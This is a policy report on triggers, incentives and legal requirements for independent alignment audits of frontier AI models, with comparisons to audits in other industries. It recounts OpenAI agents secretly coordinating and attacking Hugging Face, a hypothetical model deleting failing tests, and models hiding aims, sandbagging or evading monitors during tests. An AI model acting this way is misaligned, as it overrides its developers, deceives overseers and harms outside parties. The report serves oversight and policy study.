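**Before a large training run**, when there is no finished model to audit, an auditor could examine the previous model's faults, the monitoring plan, and the conditions under which the company would stop. Computing power is a poor guide to this kind of risk. OpenAI's internal model was similar in scale to Sol but differed in being trained for persistence and for cooperation with other agents. A threshold that covered only runs larger than any before would have missed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests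 testing when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training. That comes closer to measuring danger, but the developer would usually run the benchmarks.

Outside assessors could also examine a model during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model can hide bad aims from a final test only if it chooses well when to act on them and its reasoning is unreadable. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions, so its aims could be detected. Assessors could test such checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to each warning sign. The developer's responses matter because repeatedly training away alarming reasoning may produce a model that only sounds better. Apollo expects this work to happen during training without delaying release.

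OpenAI's findings partly support this, since the bad habits became more common during training. But the agents described those habits openly, so a careful test of the finished model might have found them too. Apollo itself is very uncertain whether hidden aims are easier to detect during training. It also plans to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard.

If audits are required **before internal deployment**, the trigger is hard to define. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the internal model, and it attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than ordinary work, so a rule about staff use might not have covered it. A rule that applied whenever a capable model gets access to tools would have covered it. OpenAI has adopted a similar trigger for its own monitoring, which now covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol.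 It also plans alignment evaluations for models that it uses only internally or to teach other models. Outsiders could confirm any of this only by working inside the company, as embedded evaluators might. In a May 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin described a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an evil Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment. That exercise tested the company's defences more than the model's aims, but it was not triggered by a release.

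If audits follow **a fixed calendar**, a company can't avoid one by delaying or renaming a release, and the auditor doesn't hold up a launch. But the audit may come at the wrong time. The first message between OpenAI's agents appeared 60 days before the main attack. If audits take place every 90 days, regardless of the training schedule, the chance that one falls within those 60 days is two in three. With an audit every 180 days it is one in three, and with a monthly audit it is certain. Even a well-timed audit might not find the messages. Between audits, the regulator has to treat results for one model as evidence about the next, which is reasonable only while models change slowly.

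After an incident, the auditor knows what to look for and the company can hardly deny that there is a problem. But somebody first has to notice the incident and work out which company's model caused it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July. A less capable victim might never have noticed the attack, and an incident that stays inside the developer's own systems may have no outside victim to report it.

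METR has called for outsiders to help find the root causes of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants legislation requiring such investigations above a set severity, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a crash. Under that rule, OpenAI couldn't have excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour. The threshold would need to include near misses, because no outsider had yet reported any harm when OpenAI's staff first saw the messages in late May.

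## What audits in other industries have achieved

An audit is useful only if the auditor investigates properly and reports what it finds. Alignment audits are too new to show how auditors behave after audits have been legally required for years, but other industries have long records. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

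Since 1996, Gujarat has required its dirtier industrial plants to submit a pollution audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

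Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The change lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
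- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

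The table shows the results for all pollutants. The last row assumes that auditors rarely reported violations that didn't exist.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit when the colleges measured | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit in auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the terms of their work rather than from better auditors.

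Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, so an honest auditor might also have recorded less pollution than the colleges did. But plants in both groups knew the audit dates, and the new system still cut false passes from 29% of readings to about 5%. If both groups prepared equally, preparation explains at most about 5 of the original 29 percentage points.

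Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. These plants probably responded most because honest reports were much more likely to get them penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

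Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They tested all the parts together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They argue that random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

Even under threat of closure, between a quarter and a third of plants filed no report in a typical year. Some had closed or changed products, and others said the rule didn't apply to them. If an AI law had a threshold for computing power or spending, developers could similarly argue that it didn't apply to them.

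Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't influence the choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also requires random assignment in its national rules, but the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the company behind the project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system also needs pooled fees and repeat audits. Both were part of the experiment, but they are harder to write into law than random assignment.

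### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, with far more money at stake. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take the bundle to a more compliant competitor, as Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

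Buyers relied on the rating because they couldn't check hundreds of mortgages themselves. The New York Times wrote in 2008 that an investor with an AAA security could forget about the mortgages behind it. Regulation also increased demand for high ratings. Banks, insurers and pension funds were sometimes legally required to hold highly rated assets, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate inquiry. A law that made an audit certificate a condition of selling an AI model would create a similar demand for certificates, and Calder would have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient auditor.

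Between 2000 and 2007, the credit rating agency Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the combined revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. In July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's began downgrading mortgage securities they had rated AAA, and eventually cut the vast majority to junk.

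Standard & Poor's replied that the housing market's decline was unprecedented and that many others had failed to foresee it, as HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports. Honest agencies might have made large mistakes with a new product and little history to learn from. But there is evidence that payment biased the ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that securities with only one agency's rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks shopped for the highest rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between an agency paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business to lose.

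Hardly anyone could correct the agencies. The Senate report says the law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from overseeing the substance of their rating models. Scholl adds that penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while refusing favourable ratings would have cost them business immediately.

### Company accounts before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

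At least one auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients and collapsed after the scandal at Enron, an energy company it audited. Enron had hidden debts and inflated profits before it failed in 2001. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an honest audit would have put both sources of income at risk.

Andersen's collapse also allowed economists to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. Its former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared the fraud then found at these companies with the fraud found elsewhere. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them shows how much usually goes undetected. The economists concluded that only about a third of frauds normally come to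 light. That third includes fraud exposed by employees, journalists and regulators, so auditors alone catch less than a third.

A regulator could similarly choose some models that had passed an alignment audit and examine them far more thoroughly to estimate how often the audits catch problems.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it had a committee of the company's board choose the auditor instead of the company's managers, though the company still pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

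The law's effect is hard to measure by comparing audits before and after 2002, because the scandals also made everyone more careful. Lamoreaux (2016) found a better comparison among foreign companies listed in the United States, since some countries let American inspectors examine local auditors and others didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate earnings less. The study wasn't randomised, but it supports the finding from Gujarat that auditors do better work when someone may check it.

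However, inspection hasn't made audits reliable. In 2023, the American board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board chooses many audits for inspection because they are risky. The accounts may also be correct even when the auditor gathered too little evidence.

Penalties as severe as Andersen's are rare. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A regulator with only a handful of qualified AI auditors would have the same problem.

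### Boeing's employees as inspectors

In aviation, a manufacturer's own employees may certify its parts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing controls their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor activated software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know about this change, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain the software.

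The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the crashes and reported in 2020. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

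This is strong evidence against relying on a developer's staff to report faults to a regulator when they aren't protected from their managers. It is weaker evidence against delegation in general, because American air travel became extremely safe while the FAA delegated much of its work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head said that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them.

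If Calder gave Heron permission to delete files after the audit and didn't report the change, the auditor would be in the same position as the FAA's training group.

### Medicines and the price of waiting

Medicines are the clearest example of products that need approval before release. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is satisfied that it is safe and effective. The company runs and pays for the trials, but FDA staff examine the data themselves. The company also pays the agency a fee, which is the same whether or not the drug is approved.

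The best-known success of premarket drug approval was keeping thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, off the American market. When its American distributor applied for approval in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for better evidence, partly because of reports of nerve damage in adults. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where doctors had received samples for trials.

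Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market without having discovered that it caused birth defects. She could do this because the company had to prove that the drug was safe, and its evidence was weak. A rule requiring a safety case before release could likewise block an AI model with a fault that no auditor had thought to look for, but it would also block safe models whose developers couldn't prove they were safe.

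Later trials also stop drugs that looked promising in earlier ones. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products with good early results that larger trials did not confirm. The problem was effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. These cases show that developers can be wrong about their own products without hiding anything, but the FDA chose the examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

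Waiting can also cause deaths. In 1992, Congress began charging drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. Subtracting the highest estimated loss from the lowest estimated gain still leaves 84,000 years of life saved.

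This is good evidence for giving a regulator enough staff to work quickly, but it doesn't show that patients would be better off without a review. Deadlines may also have drawbacks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, although the agency disputed their analysis.

Releasing a frontier model is rarely as urgent as releasing a new cancer drug, so delaying it probably does most users less harm. But a drug company with inconclusive evidence can run a larger trial whose result most experts would accept, whereas Calder has no equivalent test to prove that Heron has no hidden aims.

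### How far the comparison holds

Alignment audits currently lack several of the conditions that helped in other industries.

| | Who picks and pays | Who rechecks | What a wrong verdict costs the auditor | Agreed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old system** | The plant | Almost nobody | Its certificate, in theory | Pollution limits |
| **Gujarat, new system** | Random choice, central pool | Engineering colleges | Part of its fee | Pollution limits |
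| **Credit ratings** | The bank selling the security | Nobody with power over the models | Little at the time | A common scale, but poor models |
| **US company audits since 2002** | A board committee picks, the company pays | Public inspectors | Fines, rarely its business | Accounting standards |
| **Boeing 737 MAX** | Boeing employed the inspectors | The FAA, with incomplete information | Unclear | Detailed technical standards |
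| **Medicines** | A public agency, partly funded by fixed fees | Monitoring after sale | Public trust | Controlled trials |
| **Alignment audits in 2026** | The developer picks; payment varies | Rarely anyone | Reputation | None |

The Gujarat reform mainly made auditors more willing to measure and report pollution that instruments could already detect. For an alignment audit, the share of misaligned models that end up with a bad report is

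$$R = d \times h$$

where *d* is the share that a diligent auditor would catch and *h* is the share of those that the auditor actually reports. Suppose that a reform raised *h* from 35% to 86%, as in Gujarat. With a catch rate of 60%, it would raise *R* from 21% to about 52%. With a catch rate of 10%, *R* would rise only from 3.5% to 8.6%. Independent auditors are therefore worth much more once the methods work, and no payment scheme can make up for a test that doesn't detect the fault.

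AI audits are easier to repeat than pollution audits in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second auditor can test an exact copy of the model with the same prompts. This would expose an auditor who had skipped tests or invented results, but both audits would miss a fault if the model detected the tests and behaved differently during them.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the regulator secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. This scheme suits AI better than pollution. A regulator could include a model with a planted fault among those it sends for audit, and require any auditor who passed it to explain why.

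Products in other industries have also behaved differently during tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Researchers had noticed the problem when they measured exhaust gases on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model could learn to behave well only in tests without anyone intending it. Measuring behaviour in real use helps in both cases, but a model's outputs are harder to interpret than exhaust readings because they don't always show whether the model made an honest mistake or misled the user.

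An opinion article in The Korea Times argues that audit professions form only after someone has found a way to measure what they certify. Its examples include grain, which the Chicago Board of Trade sorted into standard grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. Its writers run an AI assurance company and have an interest in such a profession, but the argument fits the evidence. Auditors can already count how often Heron deletes a failing test, and two auditors using the same jobs could agree on the answer. They have no comparable way to measure whether Heron has a hidden aim, so the lessons from Gujarat apply much better to findings about behavior like deleting tests than to findings about hidden aims.

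## What laws, bills and agreements require now

No law in force on 4 December 2026 required an alignment audit before a frontier model could be released. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check companies' safety procedures rather than look for unintended aims in their models. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, but the developer still decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. Two bills in the US Congress would set conditions for release, one based on dangerous capabilities and the other on participation in a federal testing programme.

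The table lists the main measures, including those that bind nobody. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who it covers | What gets checked, and by whom | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and the safety chapter of its code** | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model and risk management, by the developer and usually outside evaluators | Before release and afterwards | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
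| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Process, by an auditor the developer hires | Yearly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **California SB 53** | In force | Much the same as Illinois | No audit; the developer reports its own assessments | At or before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as Illinois | No audit; the developer reports its own assessments | At or before release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
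| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | Signed; duties start between 2027 and 2029 | Auditors | Auditors' qualifications and independence, by a state agency | On registration or designation | Removal from the register |
| **California Order N-9-26** | In force | State agencies | Nothing yet; it commissioned recommendations | Recommendations due 16 November | None for developers |
| **FRONTIER Act** | In committee | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Process, by an auditor; adequacy of safeguards, by a licensed verifier | Yearly; at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
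| **American AI Security Act** | In committee | Models that the Commerce Department would define | Dangerous capabilities, by the National Security Agency | Before release | Developer generally can't release until it follows the agency's recommendations |
| **S. 2938** | Not passed | Developers of advanced AI systems | The system, in an Energy Department programme | Before release | At least $1 million a day |
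| **Executive order of 2 June** | In force, voluntary for developers | Models above a classified threshold | Hacking ability, by federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | None |
| **White House Accord** | Signed, not binding | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Company controls, by an internal team and an outside auditor | During training and deployment | None |

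### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the act with the California and New York laws, as rules under which developers assess risks and disclose what they did. This describes the two state laws fairly, but the code's safety chapter goes further.

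The chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk before release, including loss of control. It lists misalignment with human intent as a source of risk they must consider, and it calls for evaluation methods that make it harder for a model to deceive its testers, for example by sandbagging. An alignment audit would be a natural way to meet these requirements. But the chapter doesn't specifically require a search for hidden objectives, so a company could rely more on tests of whether a model can escape control.

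Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. A company can skip this step for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

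The first exception could matter a great deal for alignment, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal tests that its predecessor had apparently passed. A company that assumed the newer model was as safe as the older one would have skipped outside evaluation of the model with the worse results.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to release a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable, and to send a report on it to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance, though it can later fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to comply with the AI Act but can do so in another way.

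Britain has no law requiring frontier models to be tested before release. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. China requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing before companies offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, but the review focuses on the service's output rather than on whether the model has hidden aims.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

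Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. An auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any serious deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. This is a process audit, so the auditor can check that Calder did whatever its plan promised, which could be an alignment audit of every new version of Heron or only ten short coding jobs.

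The plan does have to explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Calder therefore couldn't ignore misalignment, but it could choose how thoroughly to check for it.

The act probably would not cover Heron's deleted tests. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to contribute in a specified way, such as by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Most of the other American measures focus on similar risks, so they would do little about faults that cost many customers a small amount each.

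The rules on reporting incidents address misalignment more directly. A developer must report within 72 hours if a model used deception to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But this rule exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. So if a model evades its monitor, the developer has to report it when this happens in ordinary work, but not when an alignment auditor provokes it in such a test.

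The exemption is sensible, because without it companies would have a reason to avoid tough tests. But the state may learn about an auditor's most worrying finding only if the company includes it in the summary of risk assessments it publishes at release. That summary must cover the results and how much outsiders were involved, though a company can report that none were.

To limit conflicts of interest, the act bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system, and the act doesn't provide for repeat audits. It also doesn't require auditors to be licensed, as the opinion article in The Korea Times points out.

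The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may ban note-taking and copying. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state's attorney general also receives a redacted copy. Anyone checking the auditor's reasoning would therefore depend partly on what the company left unredacted.

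A yearly audit would also come too late for many models. At a company that releases models as often as Anthropic, the auditor would mostly examine procedures for models that customers already had, though the audit could still improve the procedures for later ones.

The act sets one condition that a large developer must meet before deploying a model. From January 2027, the developer must have a current disclosure statement on file, listing its owners and contact details, and must pay a fee. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

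### Disclosure in two states, and rules for auditors

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same basic template as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers publish a safety plan, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. They can face penalties for false statements or for breaking their own plans. These duties are about disclosure, so a developer can meet them without commissioning an alignment audit, unless its plan promises one.

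In September 2026, California added rules for auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state before conducting a covered AI audit, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. An auditor can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, which should make it harder to present a narrow audit as a general guarantee.

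An audit is covered if it assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. No California law requires a search for hidden objectives, so someone who only searches for them may not need to register. Accountants in good standing are treated as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements. This makes sense for a process audit, but good standing doesn't show that they can test a model.

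SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditor called the independent verification organisation. A state agency will designate auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but if somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is uncertain exactly how this would affect a lawsuit, but it gives developers much less protection than immunity would, so a developer would be unwise to buy a shallow audit and expect it to settle the case.

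Governor Gavin Newsom then signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency has to publish criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. (The summary on Mondaq gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for the register of auditors.) The order also told the agency to work with national experts on recommendations about stronger measures:

- placing verification organisations inside frontier companies
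- independent checks of safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify
- wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of a model

The recommendations were due at the governor's office by 16 November. It is unclear whether they arrived on time or what they contain. The governor would need new legislation to make at least some of them binding on developers.

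### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. A developer's duties would depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argues that these thresholds spare start-ups, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

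The verifier would have a harder job than the Illinois auditor, because it would judge whether the company's plan, monitoring and safeguards are good enough as well as whether the company follows them. It would also review internal use and have access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable report, it would have seven days to say so, which is a good way to deal with outdated certificates.

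The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the simplest version, a model passes if

$$B > p\,H$$

where *B* is the value of the benefits, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose a model offers $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The model then passes if the probability is below 2%. If the verifier can say only that a hidden aim leads to catastrophe with a probability somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, the standard gives no verdict. It also tolerates more danger from a more useful model. Doubling the benefits would raise the acceptable probability to 4%.

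An unfavourable report wouldn't stop a release by itself. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it has responded or plans to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considers that response adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or not filing the required documents, but no separate fine for rejecting a recommended correction. The Commerce Department could, however, write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

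If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

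This power lets officials stop a model in an emergency, but it doesn't require models to pass a check before release. OpenAI never meant to sell the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a pre-release check would not have covered it, but this power could have. Officials would have needed to know about the model and find that it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale of $1 billion or 50 casualties.

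Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

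The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Illinois would lose little if the federal audit replaced its own, since the two are so similar. The greater drawback is that no state could easily go further, for example by requiring alignment audits before release.

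### Two bills with a release gate

The American AI Security Act comes much closer to setting a true precondition for release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

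The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could also release it if the agency missed its deadline. This addresses the complaint about endless delay, but it would allow the release of an unexamined model whenever the agency is short of staff.

The review would be a capability evaluation, looking for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model with a strong tendency to deceive its users could still pass if it wasn't much use to an attacker. The information about safety tests might reveal such a tendency, but the agency would have little reason to act on it, given the bill's stated purpose.

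An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar developers from deploying a model unless they take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The incidents the bill covers include loss of control and scheming, so of all these measures it comes nearest to making an alignment evaluation a condition of release. However, developers would only have to cooperate with the programme and would not need a satisfactory result. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted on the bill by Biometric Update, said that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and urged Congress to add reports of problems after release.

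### After the midterm elections

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

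*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal bill, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement and another state could add a stricter one. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

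Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats took full control of six more states. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the federal government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. These developments make a stricter rule more likely than it was in the summer, though none of them is a plan for alignment audits.

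### The executive order and the accord

President Trump's order 14409 of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement that concerns AI models' capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. Developers of "covered" models, meaning those above a threshold, may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

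The six companies that signed the White House Accord of 29 September agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, according to the National Law Review. Each company should also have an internal team and an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work, and both should send their reports to a board committee.

The outside auditor examines the company's controls, so this too is closer to a process audit, although checking whether monitoring can detect misaligned behaviour requires some testing of models. The one-page accord doesn't set qualifications or methods for auditors. It doesn't require anyone to publish the results or require the board to delay a release after a bad report, and there is no penalty for ignoring the accord.

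The text acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Its main value so far may be in making it harder for companies that have signed it to argue that an outside audit is unworkable.

### The unofficial gate of June 2026

The government began holding back models within weeks of an order that disclaimed any power to license them. Its export control directive of 12 June cut off Anthropic's Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, as Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*. He called the result a de facto licensing system. (His essay carries a disclaimer that it isn't OpenAI's view.)

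In Ball's account, a developer would ask to release a model to the public, and officials would refuse until somebody wrote a standard that could reassure them. That standard might be classified, and a company can't design a model to meet criteria it isn't allowed to read. Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. Officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period.

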